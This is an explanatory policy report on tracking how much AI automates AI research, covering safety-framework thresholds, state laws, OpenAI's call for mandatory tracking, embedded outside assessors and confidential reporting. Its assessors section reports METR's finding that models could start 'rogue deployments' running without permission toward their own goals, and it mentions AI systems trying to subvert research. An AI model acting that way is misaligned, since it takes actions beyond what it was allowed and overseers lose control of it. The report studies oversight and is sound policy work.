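OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against a 2024 baseline. The closest published evidence is OpenAI's survey about giving up headcount to keep agents. It implies a gain of about 1.7 times, equivalent to having an assistant who does 70% as much as a researcher. That is arguably close to the threshold, although respondents weren't asked about 2024.

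Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2025, recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development, but it is largely up to the company to judge what counts as significant.

None of these thresholds is a share of code, tasks or workdays, so a company whose published share keeps rising would still need another way to decide whether it had crossed its own threshold.

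### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company can meet this requirement by describing its procedures, as in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The law doesn't require developers to report how much of their research AI does.

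New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists the law's main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty involves reporting how much AI research and development is automated. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. The audit requirement doesn't oblige companies to measure automation either, though auditors might examine automation figures if a company relied on them in its framework.

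Chan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but Toner and colleagues found that disclosures under the EU's code of practice, like those under SB 53, reveal little about automation. They add that the Act may not cover models that a company uses internally outside the EU. Requiring reports like Anthropic's, as California's Government Operations Agency recommends, would go further than any of these laws.

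### OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

OpenAI has asked governments to require such measurement, writing in its September report that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It traced the idea to its June proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Two weeks later, OpenAI called for common international measurements in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the standards could cover how much autonomous research happens inside a company, how to report incidents, and which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. If discarding a large number of model variants without human involvement triggered a review, that could help show who selects the variants.

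OpenAI wants the US Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements that include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. The international standards would not be licences, and companies in other countries would have to report only if their own governments wrote the standards into law.

The main objection is that the government can't yet enforce such a requirement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's June proposal, argues that the proposal's obligations depend on things that don't exist, including metrics for recursive self-improvement and a system of certified assessors. Building them would take several years.

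The objection is now weaker for metrics than for assessors, since Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures within months of the commentary. But the two companies chose those measures themselves. A law that adopted them would also adopt the companies' definitions, and smaller rivals would have to follow rules written by two competitors. OpenAI says that standards shouldn't favour particular companies and that independent experts should help write them.

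### What outside assessors have checked

Outsiders gained much better access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

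None of these assessors seems to have published an audit of an automation figure. METR came closest in its October assessment of Anthropic, where it independently estimated how fast the models were improving. That estimate is a useful check on acceleration, but it doesn't show whether 26% is the right figure for the share of work that Claude leads.

METR's earlier work assessed risks from AI and did not measure how much research AI systems do. When it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It used this evidence to judge Anthropic's reasoning about risk. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether people could lose control of agents inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark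 new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without permission in pursuit of their own goals.

Auditing an automation figure needn't take much work. If assessors re-rated 300 randomly chosen tasks, they could estimate a share of about 26% to within roughly five percentage points. At half an hour per task, this would take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. They would need a larger sample if tasks were weighted by the hours they take, because a few long tasks could then change the result.

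The assessors could do this inside the company and publish only the share and how often they disagreed with the original ratings. They would also have to check for tasks missing from the records, which would take longer. Money is not the main obstacle. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement. That is about 0.14% of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026.

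### Confidential reports and industry totals

Secrecy is harder to deal with than cost. Chan and colleagues rate how feasible and how sensitive each of their proposed metrics would be.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on productivity | High | Low |
| Benchmarks of research tasks | High | Low |
| Capital share | High | Moderate |
| Lists of what agents may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
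| Defects in AI output, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

Surveys and benchmarks are the easiest metrics to publish, but they provide almost no information about who chooses model variants. The survey of high-stakes decisions would provide the most, but it is among the most sensitive and the hardest to carry out. Voluntary disclosure is therefore unlikely to show who makes these choices, even if companies publish far more than they do now.

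Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the sensitive metrics, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They think good candidates for this reporting are AI's part in high-stakes decisions, the division of compute, the capital share, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research.

Industry totals do little to keep each company's figure confidential when only a few companies report. If three report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. Totals can also hide the most important differences between companies. If AI leads 10% of the research at two companies and 70% at a third of the same size, the industry average is 30%, the same as if all three were at 30%. A government that saw the separate figures would notice the difference, but the public wouldn't. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company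 would help, although competitors might guess which one it was.

Confidential figures also need checking, because a company that wants to avoid regulation has a stronger reason to mislead a regulator than to mislead a customer. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could verify the results or collect some of the data themselves, using standard methods.

### What the experts at the CSET workshop agreed on

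The proposals from Toner and colleagues came out of a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on automated AI research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They broadly agreed that a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration was possible and that preparation should begin. They also agreed that better data would be valuable, and most supported more transparency.

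They disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off, and some expected people to keep finding new research tasks that AI couldn't do. More data might not settle this. If AI's share of research work rose from 26% to 60%, someone who expects acceleration would see the start of a feedback loop, but someone who expects a plateau could reply that AI had taken the easy tasks and that the other 40% would now limit the pace of research.

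Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to generating ideas and setting strategy. But they warn that there may be little evidence about the last of these until shortly before full automation.

One proposed measure of who makes the research choices is the share of a company's experimental compute that goes to experiments designed mainly by AI rather than by people. If that share rose from 5% to 50%, the company's leaders would be showing a lot of trust in AI's research judgement, whatever they said in public. The company could get each experiment's compute use from its cluster records, but someone would still have to decide whether people or AI had mainly designed the experiment.

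Workshop participants disagreed about whether disclosure should be voluntary and what should be public, and they didn't settle on strong policy recommendations. One option was for companies to give detailed information to the government and a more general account to the public. The US government could request the details through voluntary partnerships or require them under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. Another option was to protect whistleblowers who report dangerous research practices, since these practices may be legal and most existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct.

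Some participants with government experience worried that mandatory reporting could backfire. They had found companies fairly willing to share information informally, and a legal duty might lead companies to have lawyers review everything first. A law could also specify measures that soon go out of date. This is a serious concern because Google's percentage of AI-written code lost its usefulness within about two years. But a company that shares information informally can stop whenever the figures become embarrassing, and the public may never find out. A law could avoid some of the problem by requiring companies to report while letting an agency update the measures.

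### When a measure becomes a target

Once a reported figure has consequences, people have a reason to change the figure instead of what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy.

Suppose a law required extra safety checks at any company where AI leads more than 30% of the research, and one company was at 33%. The company could lower its share to 29.7% by having researchers approve each step in a tenth of the AI-led tasks, so that those tasks counted as collaboration. If the researchers approved every step without reading it, the public record would suggest that people had gained control when they had not.

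A target for human involvement would have the same weakness. A company required to show that people choose its model variants could easily reach a 100% sign-off rate. Faking a good result on planted bad candidates would be much harder, because reviewers would have to notice the faults. Capital share, which comes from a company's accounts, is also fairly hard to manipulate, but it measures automation poorly.

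Assessors could make manipulation harder by waiting until the work was finished to choose which tasks to examine. They could also compare measures that a company would find hard to adjust together. If the share of work that AI leads fell from 33% to 29.7% while agents' running time doubled and researchers spent no more time on review, assessors would have good reason to look at how the company had reclassified its tasks.
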